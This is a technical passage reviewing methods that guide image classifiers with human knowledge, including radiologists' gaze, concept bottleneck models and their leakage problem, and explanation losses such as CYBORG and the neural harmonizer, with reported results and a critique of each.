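The network computes a query $q_i$ for the token it is updating, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token that might contribute. All three are lists of numbers, and *d* is the length of the queries and keys. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $\alpha_{ij}$.

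*FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) applies this to chest X-rays. It uses recordings of radiologists' eye movements, reduced to fixations, the points where the gaze rested. Each fixation becomes a token, the sum of encodings for its start time, duration and location. In the cross-attention design, the queries come from 49 image patches and the keys and values from the gaze tokens. A patch showing the base of a lung can therefore receive information about a long fixation there late in the reading. The network adds this information to its existing representation of the patch. In a second design, two-way attention, the image also updates the gaze tokens.

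The table shows average accuracy in percent over five training runs. CXR-Gaze has about 1,000 X-rays in three classes (heart failure, pneumonia and normal). SIIM-ACR has over 3,000 X-rays with or without a collapsed lung, and Reflacx has about 2,600 with a range of findings.

| Input | CXR-Gaze | SIIM-ACR | Reflacx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | 60.00 | 79.20 | 50.62 |
| Image only | 81.50 | 86.32 | 64.91 |
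| Both, cross-attention | 84.11 | 84.96 | 70.06 |
| Both, two-way attention | 82.80 | 86.40 | 68.06 |

Adding gaze improved results on two of the three datasets. On SIIM-ACR, the gaze-only model gave the more common answer for every X-ray, so its 79.20% accuracy is not evidence that gaze carries diagnostic information. The gains on the other two datasets may not come entirely from gaze, because the combined models have layers that the image-only model lacks. Feeding those layers the gaze from a different patient's X-ray would separate the two effects.

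Beckmann and Risse pretrained the image part of the network on a large collection of chest X-rays, and also tried a version pretrained on ordinary photographs. With the photograph version, cross-attention raised accuracy on CXR-Gaze from 64.49% to 72.90%, but on Reflacx the gain was 1.6 points, compared with about 5 with X-ray pretraining. They say that gaze made a much larger difference with the photograph version, which is true of CXR-Gaze but not of Reflacx.

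Beckmann and Risse's comparison with an earlier gaze model, GazeGNN, gives reason to be cautious about published scores in this field. GazeGNN's reported accuracy on CXR-Gaze was 83.18%, but the test set had been used to decide when to stop training. When Beckmann and Risse used separate data for that decision, GazeGNN reached only 71.02%.

FixationFormer takes gaze as an input, so a radiologist has to look at each new X-ray before the model can use it. The tumour network in *GazeXPErT* has the same limit. A network can avoid this by predicting the gaze, as in *Following the Diagnostic Trace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One part of that network learns to produce a radiologist's attention map from the X-ray. Another part links image regions that have similar features and similar predicted attention, and passes information between them. Wu, Chen and colleagues report 88.40% accuracy on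 SIIM-ACR, compared with 84.00% for ResNet-50. However, Beckmann and Risse's image-only model reached 86.32% on that dataset, so a stronger baseline might close much of the gap.

In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025) used radiologists' gaze during training and only the X-ray afterwards. They added a trainable gaze token to a transformer and penalised differences between the model's attention and the radiologists' fixations. This raised AUC by 4.4%, although the correlation between the model's attention and the radiologists' gaze was only 0.306. Both designs again rely on a loss term to give the new component its human meaning.

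### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model puts named concepts on the only path from the input to the answer:

$$x \longrightarrow \hat{c} = g(x) \longrightarrow \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) tested the design on knee X-rays. Here *x* is the X-ray, $\hat{c}$ is a list of ten scores for concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and $\hat{y}$ is the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Converting an ordinary network is fairly simple. The developer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that compares each unit with its concept's label.

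The bottleneck is a hard constraint, since the answer can depend on the X-ray only through the ten scores. But the meaning of the scores is a soft constraint, because only the loss ties a particular unit to bone spurs. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts, where $L_C$ measures errors in the concepts and $L_Y$ errors in the answer:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concept labels, and *f* learns to predict the answer from the true labels, by minimising $\sum L_Y(f(c), y)$. In use, *f* receives the predicted concepts.
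- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, in the same way. Then *f* learns from the predicted concepts, by minimising $\sum L_Y(f(\hat{g}(x)), y)$, and can adapt to their errors.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, by minimising $\sum [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)]$. A small λ lets the concept scores drift from their labels if this improves the answer.

They also trained models to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. For a test with shifted backgrounds, they cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds between species in the test pictures. The knee results in the table are root mean square errors, which measure the typical error on the 0–3 scale. Lower is better in every column.

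| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Concepts in the loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% | not reported |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On the bird task, the bottleneck did reduce accuracy. The best model on that task used the concept labels in an additional loss but had no bottleneck, so the drop in accuracy came from the bottleneck, while the labels themselves helped.

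When the backgrounds were swapped, the bottleneck models made far fewer errors than the standard network. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, while each species appeared against only one. The bottleneck models still misclassified almost half the birds, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to protect against shortcuts.

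Training with concepts also worked better than trying to recover them after training. Koh and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the concepts from the internal values of a standard network. The average error on knee concepts was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 in the bottleneck models.

### Correcting a concept in use

The bottleneck allows a person to correct the model's reasoning on a particular case. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the second part of a knee model uses the formula

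$$\hat{y} = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.5 \times \text{bone spurs}$$

For one patient, the model scores narrowing as 1 and bone spurs as 2, and the formula gives a predicted grade of 1.8. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an image artefact and changes its score to 0. The formula then gives 0.8, without the radiologist having to estimate the grade directly. In an ordinary network, no single value stands for bone spurs, so the radiologist would have no such score to correct.

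Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, so the result does not show that a radiologist working with the model would reduce the error as much. The labels may also have made the corrections too helpful. For most concepts, the dataset contained readings only for patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A corrected value above zero for one of these concepts therefore revealed that the patient had reached that grade.

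How the model was trained affected how well corrections worked. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others, but it did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second part had learned from true concepts. In a joint knee model with λ set to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) builds further correction methods on both the independent and the joint scheme, and reports similar findings for the two.

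A correction leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model mistakes the same kind of artefact for a bone spur in the next patient, someone has to correct it again.

### Leakage

Corrections can backfire because a concept score may contain information beyond the concept, a problem called leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) traced leakage to joint training, which tends to make the concept units encode anything that helps predict the answer. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found leakage even when the concept part was trained without any information about the final task.

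The experiment used handwritten digits, and the task was to tell odd from even. The only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and every four and five was removed from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", so a model that used only the concepts should have been right 50% of the time. The sequential model reached 69% because a concept score is a probability, which varies with how much an image looks like a four or a five. For "is a four", a 9 might get 0.02 and a 0 might get 0.0001. Both mean "no", but the second part of the model can use the difference to identify the digit.

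*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a measure:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula gives how much the model's scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the digit experiment, the true concepts leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% implies that the scores removed at least 0.1 bits of it.

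Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes/no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were "yes". They then trained a joint model with units for only two of the concepts. The true values of those two determine the answer when they agree but leave it at even odds when they differ, so predicting from them alone gives an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the missing concept.

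This undermines the explanation the bottleneck is supposed to provide. A radiologist who sees a high score for bone spurs cannot tell how much of it reflects bone spurs. If the score also carries other information, correcting it deletes that information along with the mistake. This would explain why corrections increased the error in Koh and colleagues' joint model with a small λ. A shortcut can pass through the bottleneck in the same way, so the hospital's identity, for example, can still affect a diagnosis.

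Saliency maps raise a related doubt about whether concept units rely on the relevant part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for a bird's wing covered the whole bird. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, so a network could get the wing colour right by recognising the species from any part of the bird. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), a model trained on chest X-rays with labels shared across each class used nearly the same parts of the image for every concept. The evidence is not conclusive, because Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

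Mahinpei and colleagues tested several remedies. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept was unreliable because the unit often failed to learn that concept. Another method, concept whitening, removes correlations between the concept representations, but uncorrelated representations can still share information. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would close the leak in the digit experiment, where all the scores would become 0. But rounding also hides the difference between scores of 0.51 and 0.99, and even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about the input.

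More recent work aims to limit how much information each score can contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc fix. It draws on the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress data while keeping the information needed for a given purpose. In this theory, the ideal representation of a concept contains all the information about that concept and nothing else. The paper also warns that concept embedding models, a variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers to regain accuracy, tend to increase leakage.

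Removing all leakage may not be the right goal, however. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts from task leakage, in which a score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. There is a practical case for tolerating some leakage, since it raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.999 when a concept was missing. But a developer who tolerates it can no longer present the scores as the full reason for the answer.

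### Paying for the concepts

The alternative to leakage is a complete list of concepts, which takes a lot of labelling. The bird dataset came with 312 yes/no attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels. Each label came from a single online worker, and the workers disagreed about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues used majority votes. For knees, they dropped 8 of the 18 available concepts because almost no X-rays showed them and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

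Good concept labels can reduce the number of examples a model needs. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which *d* inputs determine *k* concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and all the relationships are linear apart from random noise. With a large training set, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck model, as a fraction of a standard model's, is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

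where *r* is the amount of noise in the concepts divided by the amount in the answer. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and a quarter as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the bound is about 0.21. If the concepts have four times as much noise as the answer, it rises to about 0.80. The analysis assumes that the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, which a developer can rarely be sure of.

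When the list is incomplete, the developer can add a direct connection from the input to the answer. This can recover lost accuracy, but it removes the hard constraint. If a radiologist sets bone spurs to 0, the direct connection may still carry evidence of bone spurs from the image, and the prediction may barely change.

Coglianese and Crum's objection that architectural guidance is invasive applies more to some of these designs than to others. A concept layer fits into most networks, while Linsley and colleagues' block needs a convolutional network's grid of features and FixationFormer needs a transformer's tokens. Gradient routing restricts which parts of a network particular training examples can change, and doesn't change the architecture.

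## How can guidance be written into the loss function?

Attention blocks and concept layers get their human meaning from an extra term in the loss. A developer can add such a term to an ordinary network too. The total loss then has the form

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second is the explanation loss, which measures how much an explanation of the model's output differs from the human guidance. The number λ sets the weight of the explanation loss. For examples without guidance, the developer leaves out the second term, so people need to annotate only part of the dataset.

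Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so the explanation has to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the weights, at a rate the computer can calculate. A list of the five most important regions in a picture isn't differentiable. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the list as it was, and a slightly larger change may suddenly swap one region for another. The rate of change is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weights. A map that gives every region a number doesn't have this problem, because the numbers shift a little whenever the weights do.

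Explanations also need to be fast to compute, because training needs new ones each time the weights change. LIME, the method behind Teso and Kersting's corrections, runs the model on many altered copies of each example. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed LIME at 1.54 seconds per explanation on small images of digits, compared with 0.000045 seconds for a gradient-based explanation. At those speeds, one pass through 50,000 images would take about 21 hours with LIME and about two seconds with gradients.

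### Penalising the use of irrelevant regions

The explanation that Ross and colleagues chose is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each input value changes. If brightening a pixel slightly would alter the prediction a lot, that pixel has a large gradient. People mark the parts of each example that should not matter, and the loss penalises large gradients there:

$$L = -\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

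The first term is cross-entropy, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class *k* for example *n*, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The third term is a common general-purpose penalty that keeps the weights small.

For example, a two-class X-ray model might use the score $w_1a + w_2b$, where *a* measures haziness in the lungs and *b* measures the brightness of the metal token, which a radiologist has marked as irrelevant. When the model gives one class a probability of 0.9, the derivative in the second term has size $0.8\,w_2$. The penalty is then 2.56λ if $w_2$ is 2, and 0.16λ if $w_2$ is 0.5. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the token's weight and relying more on lung haziness.

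Ross and colleagues considered making the penalty require large gradients in the relevant regions but decided against it, because a confident model's output barely changes when one relevant pixel changes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since human annotations can be imprecise.

Their main test used handwritten digits with the kind of grey corner patch that Teso and Kersting later added to pictures of clothing. In the training images, the shade of the patch was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 3 always had a patch of shade 180. In the test images, the shade was random. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on digits without patches, but only 55% after training on the images with patches. When Ross and colleagues marked the patches as irrelevant in all the training images and added the penalty,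 test accuracy returned to the level for digits without patches.

The method also works on data without a spatial layout. Ross and colleagues built a dataset of 100 examples that each combined 30 measurements of a breast tumour with four measurements of a flower, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they applied the penalty to the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

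In both tests the experimenters had planted the shortcut themselves and could mark it perfectly. A third experiment, on the grids of coloured pixels that Teso and Kersting also used, measured how much marking the method needs. Two rules, one about the four corners and one about the top row, fitted the labels equally well. An unguided network always learned the corner rule, but marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 marked grids, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

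Guidance in this experiment could either reduce or increase the amount of data needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, whereas it needed almost 10,000 without guidance. But with the corners marked as irrelevant, it did worse than an unguided network when the training set was small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn. If the solution a person prefers is harder to learn than the shortcut, forbidding the shortcut may lower accuracy until there is enough data.

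When nobody knows which features are irrelevant, a developer can use the same loss to train several models for an expert to choose from. The developer trains a model without guidance, finds the features with the largest gradients, marks them as irrelevant and trains a second model. Each repetition adds a model that relies on different evidence. On the digits with patches, the second model already matched the accuracy reached on ordinary digits. The expert only has to inspect a few trained models, but the method works only if one of them happens to rely on good evidence.

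### Matching a human map

A loss can also penalise differences between the model's saliency map and a human one. The best-developed example is *CYBORG* ("ConveYs Brain Oversight to Raise Generalization"). It uses the class activation map (CAM), which needs no input gradients because it combines values the network has already computed.

The last convolutional layer of a network turns a picture into *N* small grids, called feature maps. Each grid records where in the picture one learned feature appears. To score a class, the network averages each grid and adds up the averages, using one weight per feature for that class. The CAM applies the same weights to the grids before any averaging:

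$$s^{\text{model}} = w_1^{(c)}f_1 + w_2^{(c)}f_2 + \dots + w_N^{(c)}f_N$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_N$ are the feature maps and $w_1^{(c)}$ to $w_N^{(c)}$ are the weights for class *c*. The average of the CAM's cells equals the class score, apart from a constant, so each cell shows how much one part of the picture contributed to that score.

Suppose a network divides an X-ray into four quarters and has two features. One responds to haziness and has the grid (2, 0, 0, 0) and a weight of 1. The other responds to the metal token and has the grid (0, 0, 0, 5) and a weight of 2. The CAM is (2, 0, 0, 10). CYBORG rescales every map so its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which gives (0.2, 0, 0, 1). The loss therefore depends on where the evidence lies but not on its overall strength.

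CYBORG then combines the two penalties, averaged over the *K* examples in a batch:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L_s\big(s_k^{\text{human}}, s_k^{\text{model}}\big) - \alpha\log p_k\Big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $L_s$ measures the difference between the two maps. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the label and map terms in the loss. The first version of the method used the mean squared error for $L_s$ and fixed α at 0.5.

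With those settings, suppose a radiologist marked only the top left quarter of the X-ray, so that the human map is (1, 0, 0, 0). If the model above gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the squared differences between the maps are 0.64, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.41. The loss is

$$0.5\times 0.41 + 0.5\times(-\log 0.9) \approx 0.205 + 0.053 = 0.258$$

A second model has a map that matches the radiologist's exactly, but gives the correct label a probability of only 0.8. Its loss is

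$$0.5\times 0 + 0.5\times(-\log 0.8) \approx 0.112$$

The first model would have the lower loss if training used only the labels, because it is more confident in the right answer. With CYBORG, the second model has the lower loss unless α is above about 0.78, which gives the labels enough weight to reverse the order.

CYBORG's guidance is coarse because it shrinks the human map to the same grid as the network's CAM, which removes any finer detail in an annotator's drawing. *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (Piland, Czajka and Sweet, 2023) shows CAMs of 7×7 cells for DenseNet, one of the networks used with CYBORG. The input images measure 224×224 pixels, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels.

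### Results on faces, irises and X-rays

Boyd and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: detecting synthetic faces, iris attacks and abnormal chest X-rays. Each task had fewer than 2,000 annotated training images. For each task, they trained three standard convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception v3), ten times each, with and without the human maps. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet.

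The table gives the average AUC over the ten runs. In the "one setting" column, α is always 0.75 and $L_s$ is always structural similarity, a measure that compares patterns of brightness and contrast. For the last column, Boyd and colleagues chose $L_s$ and α separately for each task and network.

| Task | Network | Labels only | CYBORG, one setting | CYBORG, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | DenseNet | 0.528 | 0.619 | 0.714 |
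| Synthetic faces | ResNet | 0.526 | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| Synthetic faces | Inception | 0.555 | 0.628 | 0.704 |
| Iris attacks | DenseNet | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| Iris attacks | ResNet | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Iris attacks | Inception | 0.877 | 0.905 | 0.917 |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet | 0.734 | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.755 |
| Chest X-rays | Inception | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.753 |

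Guidance helped in all nine cases, and it helped most on faces, where the test was also the most demanding. Piland, Czajka and Sweet, who used the same images, report that the synthetic test faces came from six generators, only one of which had supplied training images. The real test faces also came from different collections from the training faces. Networks trained on labels alone did little better than guessing on this test. The guided DenseNet ranked a random pair of real and synthetic faces correctly about 71% of the time, which is much better but still far too unreliable for a practical detector.

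The gains on X-rays are small, between 0.016 and 0.028, but fairly consistent. The standard deviation of the guided DenseNet's AUC over ten runs was 0.004, compared with 0.024 without guidance.

The tuned figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. Boyd and colleagues tried five versions of $L_s$ and 20 values of α for each task and network, and kept the combination with the best AUC on a separate validation set. They did no similar search over settings for the networks trained on labels alone. With the single setting, the gain on faces shrinks by a third to a half. Even that setting is not a fully independent test, because they picked it for its consistent results on these same tasks.

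Accuracy on the training images approached 100% with and without the human maps. Both kinds of solution fit the labels almost perfectly, so the maps must have influenced which one the training reached. However, part of the benefit may not come from human knowledge, because replacing the human maps with random noise also raised the AUC on faces and irises.

### How many extra labels would do the same?

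Boyd and colleagues estimated how much extra data the guidance is worth by training networks on labels alone with increasingly large training sets. They kept the class proportions constant and looked for the size at which the AUC matched CYBORG's. The table gives that size as a multiple of the original training set.

| Task | Original images | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
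| Iris attacks | 765 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,988 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Synthetic faces | 1,821 | more than 10 | more than 10 | more than 10 |

The test on faces stopped at ten times the data because the original sources had no more real faces. Extra data was also least likely to help in this test because, as Boyd and colleagues point out, more pictures from the same generators add little information about other generators.

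X-rays have higher multiples than irises but smaller gains in AUC, so a high multiple does not imply a large gain. Networks trained on labels alone evidently improved so slowly with more X-rays that they needed thousands of extra images for even a small gain.

Whether guidance is worth the effort depends on how people supply it. An eye tracker recorded the radiologists' gaze while they wrote their reports, so they did no extra work, and each X-ray with gaze data was worth five or six ordinary ones. For irises, annotators had to mark each image by hand, and each marked image was worth about two and a half ordinary ones. If more labelled iris images of the right kinds were available, collecting them could easily take less work than marking images by hand.

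### Choosing the weight

CYBORG's α and the λ in the general formula do the same job. Dividing CYBORG's loss by α gives the general form with

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

An α of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a λ of about 0.33, and an α of 0.25 to a λ of 3. At α = 1 the human maps have no effect. If α is only slightly below 1, the model can still rely on a strong shortcut, because dropping it would raise the loss on the labels by more than it would lower the loss on the maps.

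At the other extreme, when α is close to 0, the labels have little effect on the loss. With α at 0.05, a model with a perfect map that gives the correct label a probability of just 0.1 has a loss of about 0.115. The X-ray model from the earlier example, which gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 but relied on the token, has a loss of about 0.395, so training would favour the model with the wrong answer. Ross and colleagues saw the same failure with input gradients, where too large a λ reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. A model that gives every input the same output has gradients of zero everywhere, so it incurs no penalty.

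Developers normally choose a setting like λ by trying several values on validation data. This can fail if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because a model that uses the shortcut will score well and the search will favour too little guidance. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are roughly equal. In their test on digits with patches, this gave the best accuracy, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Because their gradients were small, the rule led to a λ of 1,000 in most experiments.

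Boyd and colleagues chose α by validation AUC. According to Piland, Czajka and Sweet, the validation faces came from the same sources as the training faces, so the AUC did not measure performance on the unfamiliar generators. The search still selected heavy guidance for faces, with α between 0.25 and 0.45, compared with 0.55 to 0.85 for irises and X-rays. Guidance must therefore have helped even on faces from familiar sources. On data like the digits with patches, where the shortcut works perfectly in the validation set, the same search could have selected no guidance.

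It is not clear how carefully a developer has to choose α. Piland, Czajka and Sweet write that the original CYBORG study found that the weighting had little effect. But the later gap between 0.619 and 0.714 for DenseNet on faces is larger than many of the gains from guidance itself. Those two settings differed in $L_s$ as well as α, so α may not explain the whole gap.

### Comparing maps at several scales

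Human maps are rarely accurate to the pixel, and CYBORG copes with this by using a coarse grid. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, keep the fine detail but compare the maps at several scales at once. They call their method the neural harmonizer. Its explanation is an input gradient, like Ross and colleagues', so it works with any differentiable network, including transformers:

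$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\lVert z\big(P_i(g)\big)^{+} - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\Big\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The model's gradient map is *g* and the human map is φ. $P_i$ produces the *i*-th of a series of increasingly blurred and shrunken copies of a map. The function *z* rescales each copy to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only regions of above-average importance count.

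The smaller copies reduce the penalty for near misses. Suppose a person marks the second of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 0), and the model's map highlights the first, (1, 0, 0, 0). The two maps don't overlap when compared pixel by pixel. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns both into (0.5, 0), so they agree at this coarser scale. The rescaling also avoids the difficulty that led Ross and colleagues to penalise only irrelevant regions. The developer doesn't need to know how large the gradients should be, because the loss depends only on their pattern.

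The human maps came from ClickMe, the game that Linsley and colleagues had used to train their attention block. Before training anything, Fel and colleagues used these maps to compare 84 existing networks with people. They correlated each network's gradient map with the players' map of the same photograph, on a scale where 100% is again the players' agreement with each other.

The best score for agreement with people was 38%, for a DenseNet of moderate accuracy. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, identified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored only 22%, the same as a network with an accuracy of 63%. Half of the networks did no better than a single average of all the players' maps. That average mostly reflects the tendency of objects to be near the centre of a photograph.

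Fel and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because the most accurate networks have found valid evidence that people overlook, or because they are exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. The researchers consider the second explanation at least as likely, since ImageNet's labels contain errors and very high accuracy on them may not mean much. The pattern also held on a second set of human maps and in an experiment that gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal.

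The neural harmonizer improved both accuracy and agreement with people. Fel and colleagues trained four networks on all of ImageNet and applied the explanation loss to the photographs that had ClickMe maps. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by about 4%. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, improved similarly. A third, EfficientNetB0, agreed much more with people but was barely more accurate. Greater accuracy therefore need not bring the decline in agreement seen across the 84 networks, at least for networks of this size. Fel and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the largest models of the time.

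As with Linsley and colleagues' network, the higher agreement with ClickMe maps is unsurprising. The experiment with partly hidden pictures is better evidence, because the loss had no term for it. As more of each picture became visible, the guided transformer's accuracy rose at a rate closer to people's than the unguided transformer's did. However, guidance did not make maps calculated from the transformer's internal attention more like the players' maps. The correlation between them was 0.38 with guidance and 0.393 without it. Fel and colleagues infer that guidance changed how the network combines information into a decision, rather than where it directs attention.

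### Concentration and the wrong class

Collecting a map for each picture is expensive, so Piland, Czajka and Sweet tried to copy a simpler property of human maps. They noticed that CYBORG makes a network's CAMs more concentrated, and measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\log s_{ij}$$

Here the cells $s_{ij}$ of the map add up to 1. A map spread evenly over 49 cells has an entropy of 3.89, and a map with everything in one cell has an entropy of 0. The average entropy was about 3.65 for a network trained on labels alone, 3.30 with CYBORG and 3.0 for the human maps. These values correspond to an even spread over about 38, 27 and 20 cells, respectively.

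A loss can penalise high entropy without using human maps, or it can push the model's entropy towards the human average. Piland, Czajka and Sweet report that moderate pressure of this kind improved the detection of faces from unfamiliar generators. Minimising entropy as far as possible led to overfitting, probably because a network can concentrate on a shortcut as easily as on good evidence. Combining the labels, the human maps and a mild entropy penalty gave the best results.

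The usual CAM also omits part of a two-class decision. The network picks the class with the higher score, but CYBORG's loss compares people's maps with the map for only one class. Suppose a picture of a face has two regions, with a map of (6, 2) for "fake" and (6, 0) for "real". Each score is the average of its map, so the scores are 4 and 3 and the network picks "fake". The "fake" map is brightest in the first region, but that region adds the same amount to both scores. Subtracting the "real" map from the "fake" map gives (0, 2), which shows that only the second region affects the decision.

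In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) built three losses on this idea. They trained DenseNet ten times with each loss and compared the results with ordinary CYBORG training. The table shows the average AUC.

| Maps compared in the loss | Chest X-rays | Iris attacks | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class with the human map (CYBORG) | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Correct class minus wrong class, with the human map | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
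| Correct class with the human map, wrong class with its inverse | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Correct class with the human map, wrong class with the inverse of the correct-class map | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

The abstract of *Divisive Decisions* describes a general improvement over training with one map, but the figures support this only for faces. On X-rays, all three losses did slightly worse than CYBORG. On irises, the best of them gained 0.004, while results varied by about 0.09. Even on faces, the best figure of 0.651 is below the 0.714 that Boyd and colleagues reached with a tuned CYBORG loss on the same images, although the training settings were not identical. So far, a careful choice of α and $L_s$ has improved accuracy more than using both maps has, although using both makes sense in theory.

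### Reaction times

A reaction time has no spatial pattern for a loss to compare with the model's map. Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022) compared reaction time with the model's processing time in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*. They used a network with five classifiers at increasing depths. A picture exits at the first classifier that is confident enough, so easy pictures can exit early while hard ones continue to a later classifier.

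To collect the human times, the researchers showed online workers five pictures of one kind of object and asked them to find the first matching picture in a second row. This produced over 200,000 measurements and an average time for each of 12,428 training pictures. The researchers divided the times into five equal groups and assigned the fastest group to the first exit and the slowest to the last. The loss adds the distance between the assigned exit and the actual one:

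$$L = -\log p + \lvert e_{\text{human}} - e_{\text{model}}\rvert$$

For example, an average time of 5.5 seconds corresponds to exit 2. If the picture leaves the network at exit 4, the second term is 2.

The aim was open set recognition, in which a model must classify objects of known kinds and reject objects of kinds it was not trained on. There were 293 known and 42 unknown kinds. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs.

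| Test | Labels only | With reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds, training pictures | 72.56 | 72.10 |
| Known kinds, new pictures | 26.67 | 36.48 |
| Unknown kinds rejected | 21.05 | 54.23 |

The model improved both at rejecting unknown objects and at classifying known ones. Rejecting everything would have improved only the first. The gain on known kinds is uncertain because the accuracy of the networks trained on labels alone varied between runs, with a standard error of 7.76 percentage points. The gain on unknown kinds is much larger than the variation between runs.

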